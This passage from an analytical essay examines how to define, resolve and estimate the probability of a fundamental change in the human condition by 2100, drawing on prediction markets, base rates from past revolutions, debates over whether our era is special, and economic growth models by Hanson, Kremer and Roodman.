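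Hindsight is less of a problem for a question about fundamental change, because the experts would be judging what happened, not what someone should have expected. Familiarity is a bigger problem, because an expert born in 2040 would have grown up with most of the changes and might find them ordinary, just as few people now marvel at clean tap water. A panel of historians would at least have practice in imagining life before familiar things existed. But forecasters today would still have to guess what those historians will mean by "fundamental", which is the uncertainty the criteria were supposed to remove.

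### Imagined visitors from the present

Barnett's Manifold market *Will Earth be a utopia for humans in the year 2100?* applies today's standards to a future society. The resolver has to imagine that 10,000 randomly selected adults from 2023 spend a year in the world of 2100, then answer an anonymous survey when they return. The market resolves yes if at least four-fifths of respondents would agree that the society had all nine listed features. It stood at 26 per cent.

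The features include almost no involuntary death or disease, freedom of thought, and a safety net below which nobody can fall. People must be able to cure their own mental illnesses and expand their minds safely. Visitors must be free to explore, meet people privately and get honest answers, which guards against a staged tour. Barnett also requires one connected society in which every large part qualifies. He said he wanted to exclude an Earth that is one-third dystopia, but would still count a group that broke off contact and kept to the same principles.

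Requiring all nine features makes the four-fifths majority harder to reach than it looks. If a visitor's judgements about the features were independent and equally likely to be favourable, each would need a probability of 0.8^(1/9), or about 97.6 per cent, for four-fifths of visitors to accept all nine. Real judgements would be correlated, which makes the majority easier to reach, and Barnett tells visitors to interpret the features charitably and as rough rules. The answer would still be no if a quarter of visitors found the same feature missing.

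The visitors would notice everything that residents took for granted. But nobody can send them, so the resolver has to guess what they would say. Barnett allows many kinds of evidence, including simulations of people from 2023, as long as the simulations aren't significantly harmed. The ability to run such simulations in 2100 would almost be enough by itself to show that something fundamental had changed.

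Barnett or his delegate may also replace flawed wording at their sole discretion. This will probably prevent absurd resolutions, but it means traders have to forecast the resolver's judgment as well as events.

A utopia is also different from a fundamental change. A world with the nine features would almost certainly have changed fundamentally, but a world could change just as deeply and fail on freedom or happiness, so the 26 per cent is a poor guide to how likely fundamental change is. A writer could keep the visitors from 2025 but change the survey, telling them how their ancestors lived in 1750 and asking whether life in 2100 differs from their own at least as much as their own differs from life in 1750. The writer could back-test this version, unlike Barnett's, by asking historians how a villager from 1500 would have judged 1750.

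Fixed numbers are the best main rule for the question about 2100, since two strangers can apply them and get the same result. Experts are more useful for estimating those numbers when the official sources fail. Imagined visitors are best used to check the draft. The writer has chosen the wrong numbers if they would give a "no" in a world that would astound the visitors.

### Extinction, single countries and other hard cases

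Nobody can resolve a question after human extinction. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) is a question about when the last human will die. It is scheduled to resolve in 2300, but nobody would be left to enter the answer. Manifold's *When will society collapse?* notes the same difficulty for collapse and treats the market as a way to see what the crowd feels.

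A separate question for extinction already exists. jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, drew about 1,800 forecasters and a community prediction of 1 per cent. The main question can therefore be void if humanity dies out, which makes its forecast conditional on survival:

P(yes | survival) = P(yes and survival) ÷ P(survival)

Someone who gives a 15 per cent chance to a fundamental change that humanity survives and a 5 per cent chance to extinction should enter 15 ÷ 95, or about 15.8 per cent, as the probability of fundamental change if humanity survives.

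A rule needs to say whether a change confined to one country counts. Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* covers any highly developed country with more than 2 million people, or about one four-thousandth of humanity. Ireland's recorded GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved assets there, although the question's description says that growth of 20 to 30 per cent has never happened in a developed nation. The words "due to AI" would exclude a similar jump only if someone could separate AI's contribution from everything else in the national accounts.

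Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?* requires the countries involved to have 30 per cent of the world's output or 50 per cent of its population. Population is the better measure for a question about the human condition, because a few rich countries could meet an output threshold by themselves. Using the world median has much the same effect and doesn't require a list of countries.

The rule also needs to say whether a temporary change counts. Under the rules of Manifold's population market, a temporary fall caused by a single war, pandemic or disaster does not. This is reasonable, but an administrator has to identify the cause and wait to see whether growth resumes. It is simpler to require the new condition to last for a set number of years. Five years would exclude most freak results, but would also miss a real change that arrived in 2097.

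A slow change may have no date, just as nobody can name the year farming became the normal way to live. The rule doesn't need a date if it only compares conditions in 2025 with conditions in the years just before 2100. If a change is still under way then, the question resolves no unless the change has already reached the threshold.

Digital minds are the hardest case, because every per-person average depends on whether they count as people. Suppose the world of 2095 has ten billion biological humans, 90 billion digital minds and an output of 1,000 trillion dollars. Output per head is 100,000 dollars if only biological humans count and 10,000 dollars if digital minds count too. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024) therefore has two versions, one that counts only biological humans and one that adds digital ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence,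 is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. The median forecast was about 11 per cent higher when digital humans counted, but each version had only about fifteen forecasters and the two ranges of forecasts overlapped almost completely.

Other writers have used different criteria for who counts as human. Barnett's utopia can consist of uploaded people alone, if they have something like citizenship. King includes non-biological successors if biological humans became them voluntarily. Under the Dyson sphere question, a structure built by a rogue AI from Earth counts as the work of "human civilization". That may be reasonable for a question about engineering, but a machine's achievements don't show that any human lives differently.

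### A draft of the rule

This draft uses three measures and requires two of them to reach set levels, which are deliberately strict. Average income rose too little in the nineteenth century to pass the tenfold test. From 1800 to 2000, it would have passed only with DeLong's correction for new goods.

1. If humanity survives to 2100, will the human condition change fundamentally before then? The answer is yes if line 2 holds, or line 3 holds, in five consecutive calendar years, the last of them no later than 2099.
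2. Transformation means that at least two of these are true of the world: median income, adjusted for prices, is ten times its 2025 level or more; life expectancy at birth is at least 100 years; fewer than a quarter of people aged 20 to 64 live mainly from their own or their household's work.
3. Collapse means that at least two of these are true of the world: median income is below a fifth of its 2025 level; life expectancy at birth is below 45 years; more than half of households produce most of their own food.
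4. Only biological humans count as people.
5. Use the World Bank for income, the United Nations for life expectancy, and the International Labour Organization for work and food production. If a source ends, use its successor. If it has none, use the median of published estimates that cover at least 80 per cent of people, and if there are none, the estimate of the panel in line 8.
6. Take the figures for 2025 and for later years from the same edition, the latest available at resolution.
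7. Every ten years, the platform publishes the current values and names replacements for sources that have ended. If the platform closes, a university library named with the question takes over its duties.
8. Nine experts, nominated by scientific academies on at least three continents, settle disputes by six votes. They decide whether a measure has reached its level, not whether a change seems fundamental. Without six votes, the question resolves Ambiguous.
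9. The question resolves yes two years after the figures for the fifth qualifying year come out, and later events don't reverse it. Otherwise it resolves no on 31 December 2102.
10. If fewer than 10,000 humans are alive on 1 January 2100 and the question has not already resolved, it is void.

The ten-yearly update in line 7 resembles Barnett and Besiroglu's proposal to run their bet as a series of two-year contracts. Regular renewal keeps somebody responsible for the question. It also means that people usually choose a replacement source decades before they know which answer it will support.

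### Most people move into computers

Suppose that between 2075 and 2095 eight of the world's ten billion people choose to be uploaded, as Bostrom imagined, and live on as software. The two billion who decline have three times today's income, live to 88 and still go to work. Line 4 excludes the eight billion who uploaded, so the rule's answer is no even though most of humanity has changed fundamentally.

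If scanning a brain destroys the body and registrars record each case as a death, recorded deaths would rise by 400 million a year, or 4 per cent of the population in the first year. If every age group faced that risk, life expectancy would be about 25, which meets one of the two conditions for collapse. If the last two billion people also changed their minds and were scanned before 2100, line 10 would void the question because no biological humans would be left.

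King's wording suggests a fix. Line 4 becomes: "A person is a biological human, or a mind that continues a biological human's life by that human's choice. Moving into a computer is not a death. All copies of one human count as one person, and minds that were never human do not count." Line 10 then refers to people in this sense. Counting all copies as one person prevents anyone from shifting the world median by making a trillion copies of themselves.

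Philosophers disagree about whether an upload continues the original person's life or only resembles that person, and the panel couldn't settle the question by measurement. The revised line stipulates an answer so that forecasters know what they are predicting. Someone who thinks every upload is a death will disagree with the result but can still forecast it.

### Everything becomes free

In a hypothetical 2090, machines supply everyone with free food, housing and medical care. Hardly anyone works, and life expectancy is 95. People buy so little that median income, which mostly reflects what they earn and spend, has fallen below a fifth of its 2025 level. This society meets only the work condition in line 2, so the rule doesn't count it as a transformation. If household machines also grow the food, most households produce their own, which together with the fall in income meets two conditions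 in line 3. An administrator applying the rule literally would then have to record a collapse, even though people live more comfortably than ever before.

The income conditions should therefore describe what people can have, whether or not anyone pays for it. The writer attaches a list, in physical amounts, of the food, living space, heating, travel and medical care that a person on ten times the median income typically bought in 2025. The transformation condition is met if the median person can obtain everything on the list. The collapse condition uses a second list, for a person on a fifth of the median income, and is met if the median person can't obtain more than what is on it. The food condition in line 3 becomes "more than half of adults spend most of their working time producing food", which excludes people whose machines grow food for them.

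Physical lists leave out goods that nobody had in 2025, so they will understate some improvements. But they avoid the need to compare prices across 75 years, by the end of which most goods may be new.

The two repairs can conflict. If most people are software, the median person has no use for food or heating, and a list of square metres and kilowatt-hours would be a poor measure of how well they live. The list needs one more sentence, allowing any substitute that the person freely accepts in place of an item. The panel would have to judge whether people had accepted freely, probably by asking uploaded people who could still choose a physical home and had turned it down.

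## Estimating a starting probability from past revolutions

On the strictest reading of Bostrom's remark, two fundamental changes have happened so far. To turn that count into a base rate, a forecaster has to divide it by something, most obviously time. If the forecaster uses the whole history of our species, a third change before 2100 looks almost impossible. Dividing by the number of people who have ever lived instead puts the chance at nearly one in six.

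### One count, three clocks

Assume for the moment that fundamental changes arrive at a constant average rate. If k of them have happened over a stretch T, the chance of at least one more during a further stretch t is

P = 1 − e^(−k·t/T)

where k·t/T is the expected number of new changes. When that number is small, P is almost equal to it. T and t can be centuries, but they can also be anything else that accumulates, such as births, so the choice of unit amounts to a choice of clock.

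*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and farming began roughly 120 centuries ago. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, another 9.5 billion people will be born in the 73 years before 2100.

| Clock | Stretch so far (T) | Stretch until 2100 (t) | Chance of a third change |
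|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of our species | 3,000 | 0.73 | 0.05% |
| Centuries since farming began | 120 | 0.73 | 1.2% |
| People born | 117 billion | 9.5 billion | 15% |

The top and bottom rows use the same two events but differ by a factor of 300 because they rest on different guesses about what causes revolutions. The top row is calculated as if revolutions were like asteroid strikes, equally likely in any century. The bottom row is calculated as if people cause them, so a century with billions of inhabitants has more chances of one than a century with a few million.

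History helps somewhat with the choice. If two events fell at random over 300,000 years, the chance that both would land in the last 12,000 would be 0.04², or about 1 in 600. If they fell at random among births instead, the chance that both would land in the farming era would be about 85 per cent, because on the Bureau's figures only about 9 billion people were born before 8000 BCE. Some of this contrast comes from hindsight, because we choose the 12,000-year window after seeing where the events fell. Even so, the species clock fits the record so badly that I would give it very little weight.

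The farming clock is harder to dismiss because there is a decent reason for its starting date. The climate of the last ice age may have made farming impractical almost everywhere. But the clock still gives the century after 9000 BCE, when a few million people were alive, the same weight as this one.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Dividing events by centuries breaks down when there are few events. Someone who had seen no revolutions at all would have to put the chance of one at zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this in the eighteenth century. Suppose each century has the same unknown chance p of containing a fundamental change, and that before looking at any history we treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N centuries, k of which contained a change, the average value of p is

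(k + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, which one of the Manifold markets also used for humanity's survival. Here we start from a flat prior (α = β = 1), which has the same effect as adding two centuries to the record, one with a revolution and one without.

With two changes in 120 centuries, the rule gives 3 ÷ 122, or about 2.5 per cent per century, compared with 1.7 per cent from plain division. Over the 73 years left before 2100, the chance is 1.8 per cent instead of 1.2. With 3,000 centuries, the rule gives 3 ÷ 3,002, which is 0.1 per cent per century and 0.07 per cent by 2100. For the people clock, we can divide the 117 billion births into 12.3 blocks of 9.5 billion, and the rule gives 3 ÷ 14.3, or 21 per cent.

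In every case the rule raises the estimate by about half, entirely because it adds one imaginary revolution to the count. With two hundred real revolutions, the addition would hardly matter. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds half an event and half a non-event, which gives 2.5 ÷ 121, or 2.1 per cent per century on the farming clock. We can't determine from the historical record which of these is right, but the choice between them changes the estimate far less than the choice of clock does.

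### How little two cases can support

Two events are compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. The standard 95 per cent interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2 expected events. That puts the chance of another change by 2100 between 2 and 44 per cent on the people clock, and between about 0.15 and 4.3 per cent on the farming clock. These intervals assume that the clock is right and the rate is constant, so the real uncertainty is wider.

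The farming clock also overestimates the rate of change because it starts with the Agricultural Revolution and then counts that revolution as one of its two events. A period chosen to begin with an event is certain to contain at least one. The count should include only the one change in the 120 centuries after the Agricultural Revolution. Plain division then gives a probability of 0.6 per cent by 2100 instead of 1.2, and Laplace's rule gives 1.2 per cent instead of 1.8. The people clock starts long before farming, so it doesn't need this correction.

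The estimate also depends on which revolutions are counted. Bostrom has given both a shorter and a longer list, and other people would add writing, printing or computing. The table recalculates the plain rates.

| Changes counted | Species clock | Farming clock | People clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture only | 0.02% | 0.6% | 8% |
| Agriculture and industry | 0.05% | 1.2% | 15% |
| Both, plus computing | 0.07% | 1.8% | 22% |
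| Both, plus computing, writing and printing | 0.12% | 3.0% | 33% |

The last row gives the probability of a different event, a change at least as deep as printing, so its higher figure isn't evidence that a revolution is more likely. The past events counted in the numerator have to meet the same threshold as the event in the question.

The longer list also undermines the assumption of a constant rate. Farming began roughly 6,700 years before writing, which came roughly 4,700 years before Gutenberg, but only about 300 years passed between Gutenberg and steam, and under 200 between steam and the computer. The gaps probably shrink both because revolutions have been arriving faster and because people who compile such lists remember recent events much better. Nobody knows how many equally deep changes went unrecorded before writing, and a list compiled in 2500 might leave out computing.

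The last adjustment is for timing. All these figures are for a revolution that *begins* by 2100, but the draft rule requires its effects to have arrived by then. If they took as long to appear as those of the Industrial Revolution, the revolution might have to begin by 2060. Only about 4.4 billion more people will be born before then, which lowers the people clock's estimate from 15 per cent to 7. Technology spreads faster now than it did in 1800, so the full reduction is probably too large, but the estimate should still be somewhat lower.

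The rates also do not cover collapse, which the draft rule counts as a yes. There has been no lasting worldwide collapse in the 120 centuries since farming began, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ 122, or 0.8 per cent, per century. That figure is a doubtful guide because nuclear weapons did not exist for almost all of that time.

### Should we assume that our own time is ordinary?

Some people think a forecaster should start from a much lower probability than the people clock gives, because believing that one lives in a special time is a common mistake. In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that observers on Earth have no privileged position in the universe. The essayist Freddie deBoer argues in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* that commentators should assume, by default, that they have no privileged position in history either.

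He is arguing against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform human life soon. DeBoer adds a conservative 50,000 future years to the 250,000 that humans have existed, and calculates that a 100-year life covers 0.33 per cent of the total. He asks whether it isn't a very bad assumption that so small a share contains the most important period. The correct figure is 0.033 per cent, which makes his argument stronger.

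His other arguments are better than the division. He argues that everyone is inclined to overrate the present because they experience the world from the centre of it. He makes the same point in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, where he admits that he has to remind himself of it too. He also argues that progress slowed about fifty years ago. He says electrification, sanitation, germ theory, flight and the other advances of roughly 1830 to 1970 did far more for people than the iPhone. He grants that we could be living in a special time, but calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

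The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the people deBoer had accused of breaking the principle, begins his reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), by checking the method against known events. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. That happened within deBoer's lifetime, as did a climate shock that Alexander considers the biggest in at least several millennia. If dangers were spread evenly over 300,000 years, each of these events would have had about a one in three thousand chance of falling within his lifetime, so it makes more sense to conclude that dangers aren't spread evenly.

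Alexander then sorts events by what their likelihood depends on. The chance of an asteroid strike depends on how many years pass, so deBoer's arithmetic is right for asteroids. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to live in a populous age, so the relevant figure is the share of all humans who are alive now, about 7 per cent. For inventions, he prefers to measure time by progress in technology and the economy, which amounts to counting economic doublings. After looking at several measures, he guesses that 15 per cent of the progress in history has come within deBoer's lifetime. Since two changes as big as agriculture or industry have happened, he doubles this to get a prior of about 30 per cent that another one comes within a lifetime.

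DeBoer had already mentioned the 7 per cent to correct the myth that most of the people who ever lived are alive today. He is right that the myth is far off, but he didn't see that the 7 per cent also bears on his own figure of 0.033 per cent. It is about 200 times larger, so the present is a large part of human history when measured by people instead of years.

Alexander's estimate of 30 per cent is less reliable than it looks, however. Doubling 15 per cent gives the expected number of changes, and the chance of at least one is slightly lower, at 1 − 0.85², or 28 per cent. He also assumes that the next lifetime will contain as large a share of progress as the last one did, which deBoer disputes because he thinks progress has slowed. The estimate also covers a whole lifetime, not the 73 years to 2100. Alexander checks it by noting that the last such change was three or four lifetimes ago.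 That fits 30 per cent quite well, but a single interval is too little evidence to test a rate.

DeBoer also conflates the odds of living in the most important period in history with the odds of living in a particularly important one. These need different calculations because history can have many particularly important periods but only one most important period. Living in a particularly important period is fairly common even on his preferred timescale of 300,000 years. A 100-year life placed at random in that span has a probability of about (100 + L) ÷ 300,000 of overlapping a period of L years. If the change to farming took 6,000 years, about 2 per cent of such lives would overlap it.

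On priors specifically, Alexander's argument is stronger than deBoer's. DeBoer is right that people are biased towards finding their own age remarkable, and measuring time differently doesn't remove that bias. But the bias is only a reason to discount the evidence people offer that their age is remarkable. We can't use it to work out how probable that was before seeing the evidence.

### The most influential century and a century of great change

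In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) makes the sceptical argument more carefully. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person could do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He examines the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

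MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption that, before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who will ever exist. If m people out of n have some property, your chance of being one of them is m/n. For example, the prior chance that you are among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, which he compares to dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

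Such a small prior doesn't rule out a claim by itself. Any particular order of cards in a shuffled pack is extremely unlikely, yet we believe our eyes when we see one. But if the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the idea that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the same way as the perfect order, because we could easily have arrived at it by reasoning badly. He quotes Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin more than 2,000 years ago, who urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

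MacAskill's second argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms and knew nothing about most of the dangers to humanity's survival. Such a person would have done better to pass their resources on to us than to spend them on improving the distant future. Since knowledge is still growing, MacAskill expects that we would likewise do better to pass our resources on to our descendants.

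Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, thinks the first argument addresses a different question from Parfit's. Parfit called this period decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and fills the galaxy. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Mogensen drops that assumption and treats N, the number of people still to come (in millions), as uncertain. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people is then the average of 1/N, written E(1/N), which is not the same as 1/E(N), one divided by the average of N.

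The average of 1/N depends mostly on the small values of N, whereas the large values dominate the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, in which case N is 7,700, this possibility contributes 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior, however large the population might be if humanity survives. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

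Mogensen also applies the self-sampling assumption to the induction, which depends on our being more influential than everyone before us. By MacAskill's own method, that ought to be very unlikely too. The ranking of past eras also depends on which activities count as direct spending and which as investment. MacAskill counts time spent winning people over to impartial altruism as investment, but seems to treat shaping the values of one's age as direct spending.

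Toby Ord would start from a Jeffreys prior instead, which treats the hinge as an event that could happen in any period but hasn't yet. With no such event in 3,000 centuries, the chance per century is 0.5 ÷ 3,001, or about 1 in 6,000. With none in 12.3 blocks of births, the chance for the next block is 0.5 ÷ 13.3, or nearly 4 per cent. MacAskill objects in a footnote that the answer depends heavily on where one starts counting, and that nobody would use this method for "funniest person ever". The first objection is fair and applies to every base rate in this section. The second seems weaker to me, because a permanent event such as extinction rules out later ones, whereas the funniest person so far can be surpassed.

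All of this matters less for a question about 2100 than it first appears, because a century can bring great change without being the most influential century. Imagine 10,000 more centuries in which a change as deep as the Industrial Revolution comes every 50 centuries on average. There would be about 200 such changes, so each century would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing one. By MacAskill's reasoning, its chance of being the most influential would be 1 in 10,000. If the future lasted a million centuries instead, that chance would fall to 1 in a million, while the chance of a great change would stay at about 2 per cent. A period can also be influential without bringing great change. For example, a decision that averted a nuclear war might make a decade extremely influential while leaving daily life as it was.

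So it is a mistake to quote MacAskill's prior against a forecast of fundamental change, and he doesn't use it that way himself. He finds the present unusual in several respects, especially its rate of economic growth, and thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years.

### How far evidence should move the number

The usual way to update a base rate is to work in odds:

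odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a fundamental change were coming than if it weren't. If a forecaster would expect to see AI progress like today's in 90 per cent of the worlds that change fundamentally by 2100 and in 30 per cent of those that don't, the factor is 3. These figures are illustrative, and judging the actual technologies is a separate task.

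| Starting probability | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 10 | Factor needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (species clock) | 0.15% | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| 1.2% (farming clock) | 3.5% | 11% | 82 |
| 15% (people clock) | 35% | 64% | 6 |

DeBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable in the first row but not in the last. MacAskill points out that a well-run medical trial with a result just past the usual threshold for significance multiplies the odds by about 3, and that statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. Moving from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires a factor of about 10 million, and he doubts that informal arguments about future technology could ever be strong enough. A forecaster using the people clock needs a factor of only about 6 to reach even odds, and informal arguments might be strong enough for that.

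The rate of false alarms limits how large the factor can be. If well-informed people in one past century out of ten would have found equally convincing signs of an approaching transformation, and been wrong, the factor can't be more than 10. Li Si and deBoer's point about bias belong in this part of the calculation. I don't know the true rate. Prophets of upheaval are easy to find in any century, but very few of them were looking at anything like measured trends.

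A forecaster should still move away from the prior when the evidence against it is strong. Alexander gives the example of someone born in Los Angeles, who had a prior chance of 0.05 per cent of being born there but should drop that number on seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward. One reader who replied to deBoer's essay compared relying on the prior to quoting the accident rate for airliners after a wing has come off. The logic is right, but the comparison assumes that the wing has come off, which is the point in dispute. MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he has "really changed" his view on AI timelines and takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He cited recent progress in AI, which he could take into account without changing any theory of priors.

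I would start between 5 and 10 per cent. An equal mixture of the farming and people clocks gives 8 per cent. I would lean towards the people clock, because inventions come from people rather than from the passage of time, and then lower the figure to account for revolutions that begin too late for their effects to show by 2100. Starting at 2 or 15 per cent is also defensible, and applying the later evidence to both figures would show how much of the final forecast comes from the choice of clock.

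Evidence used to adjust the starting probability has to be new. The people clock already gives a high probability because the world is so populous, so the size of today's population can't raise the forecast again, and neither can the size of the research workforce to the extent that it just reflects population. Similarly, a forecaster who counted computing as a past revolution has already used part of the case for AI.

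## Extrapolating economic growth

A forecaster can get a second estimate, without counting revolutions, by extending the record of gross world product (GWP) to 2100. The record supports two very different extensions, because growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years but income per head in the leading economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for the past 200. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) compares the two. GWP growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less this century if the recent pattern holds, whereas GWP becomes infinite around 2047 if the long-run acceleration continues.

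### Income in 2100 at four growth rates

After 73 years of growth at a yearly rate g, income per head is (1 + g)⁷³ times today's level. The last column of the table uses the income thresholds of 2.4, 5.2, 10 and 33 times today's income.

| Growth per year | Income in 2100 compared with today | Years needed to grow tenfold | Thresholds crossed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 times | 231 | None |
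| 2% | 4.2 times | 116 | 2.4 times |
| 3% | 8.7 times | 78 | 2.4 and 5.2 times |
| 30% | About 200 million times | 9 | All four |

At 3 per cent a year, income grows tenfold about five years too late. The draft rule's five-year requirement is slightly stricter because income would have to reach ten times its 2025 level by 2095, which takes growth of 3.3 per cent a year.

Growth of GWP by 30 per cent a year or more, which doubles output in under three years, is the usual definition of explosive growth. Nobody expects it to last for 73 years, but a short burst would be enough. If income grew by 2 per cent a year until 2091 and then by 30 per cent for four years, it would stand at 10.6 times its 2025 level in 2095. Almost everything therefore depends on whether growth speeds up at some point, and hardly anything on how long the fast growth lasts. (The draft rule uses median income, so the burst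 would also have to reach ordinary people.)

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three such modes to estimates of world output since two million BCE.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of world output |
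|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 so far |

He joins an old mode to a new one with the formula

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. With a large a, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is abrupt. With a close to zero, the two growth rates blend and the switch is very slow. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

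Economic output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode of growth brought a similar speedup, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson illustrates this with a mode that starts to affect growth noticeably in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BCE to 2040.

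The next mode's arrival date is much less certain than its speed. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. If we count only the growth of each mode's own output after it became dominant, the date is 2067 or 2075. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

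That caution is justified, since the forecast is based on only two transitions, or three if one includes Hanson's comparison with the growth of animal brains. He did test his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. A simpler version, which adds the modes together, gave a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The version in the table, which he prefers, gave a 22-fold rise.

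The table's version has done no better since. Its formula implies that world output should have been growing by about 5.7 per cent a year when industry overtook the old mode in 2020, on its way to 11.6 per cent. Output actually grew by 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. Hanson also checked the earlier transition in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He says recent archaeology supports a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago, as his model implies, rather than a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. If so, his account of the past looks better, but this isn't evidence about whether a fourth mode exists.

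### Kremer's equation and its infinity

Hanson describes the accelerations without explaining them. The economist Michael Kremer's explanation starts with the fact that any number of people can use an idea, such as a plough design, at once. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people produces twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

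Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with Malthus's assumption that population rises to whatever level technology can feed. More people produce more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and those people produce still more ideas. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself:

(dP/dt) ÷ P = cP

where P is population and c is a constant. The solution is

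P = 1 ÷ (c(t₀ − t))

This is the same hyperbola as in the back-test of the pace rule. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time left before t₀. That time is 1 divided by the current growth rate, so a population growing by 1 per cent a year would reach t₀ in 100 years.

Kremer tested his model by comparing the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. The places that started with more people developed technology faster, as his model implies. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern for output, with growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the world economy. But DeLong derived his early output figures from population estimates, so this pattern is weaker support than it seems.

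Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had already fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, although the world was producing more food than ever.

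The fall in births broke Kremer's loop, which had been speeding up total growth, because higher output no longer led to more people. Voth argues in *Culture and the Great Escape* that sustained growth in living standards required this change, since population growth had to stay low even when wages rose.

### Roodman's random shocks

Kremer's curve is perfectly smooth, and history is not. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, added chance to the equation. Put informally, his version is

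growth rate = s·yᴮ + δ + random shock

where y is GWP, s reflects how much output people reinvest, and δ is the rate at which things and knowledge are lost. The exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on size. With B = 0, growth is steady on average. With B = 1, it is proportional to size, as in Kremer's equation. Without shocks or losses, any B above zero leads to infinity, and the time left is 1 ÷ (B × the current growth rate).

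Roodman's model accounts for how the effects of shocks accumulate over time. For example, a plague that delays an invention by a century also delays everything that depends on the invention. Using data since 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median year in which GWP becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the chance that GWP never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Other choices of data give medians from 2041 to 2060.

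That last figure depends on the equation being right, and Roodman's checks show where it fits the data badly. Growth was unusually high relative to the equation's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below them.

With B = 0.55 and 28 years to go from 2019 to the infinity in 2047, Roodman's equation implies that GWP should have been growing by roughly 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. The world averaged only 3.7 per cent from 2000 to 2019. Starting from that lower rate moves the infinity to about 2069, which is still before 2100, so slow recent growth alone does not make the case for steady growth. The bigger problem for the equation is that the growth rate should have kept rising since 1960 and did not.

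The equation also works much less well for the quantities that matter most to the human condition. When fitted to population, it gives a median date of 2175, with a standard error of almost 48 years. When fitted to income per head, it typically produces a history in which income becomes infinite by 6600 BCE. Roodman did not intend it for income per head, which people cannot reinvest as they reinvest output, but forecasters who need a figure for the median person have reason to be wary of using its dates.

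Roodman treats infinite output as a sign that the equation omits something that will start to matter, such as natural resources, rather than as a forecast. In one simulation, he lets economic activity use up resources faster than they recover, and output soars and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Since the draft rule counts lasting collapse as a yes, instability raises the probability of a yes through both explosive growth and collapse.

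### How much the early data can show

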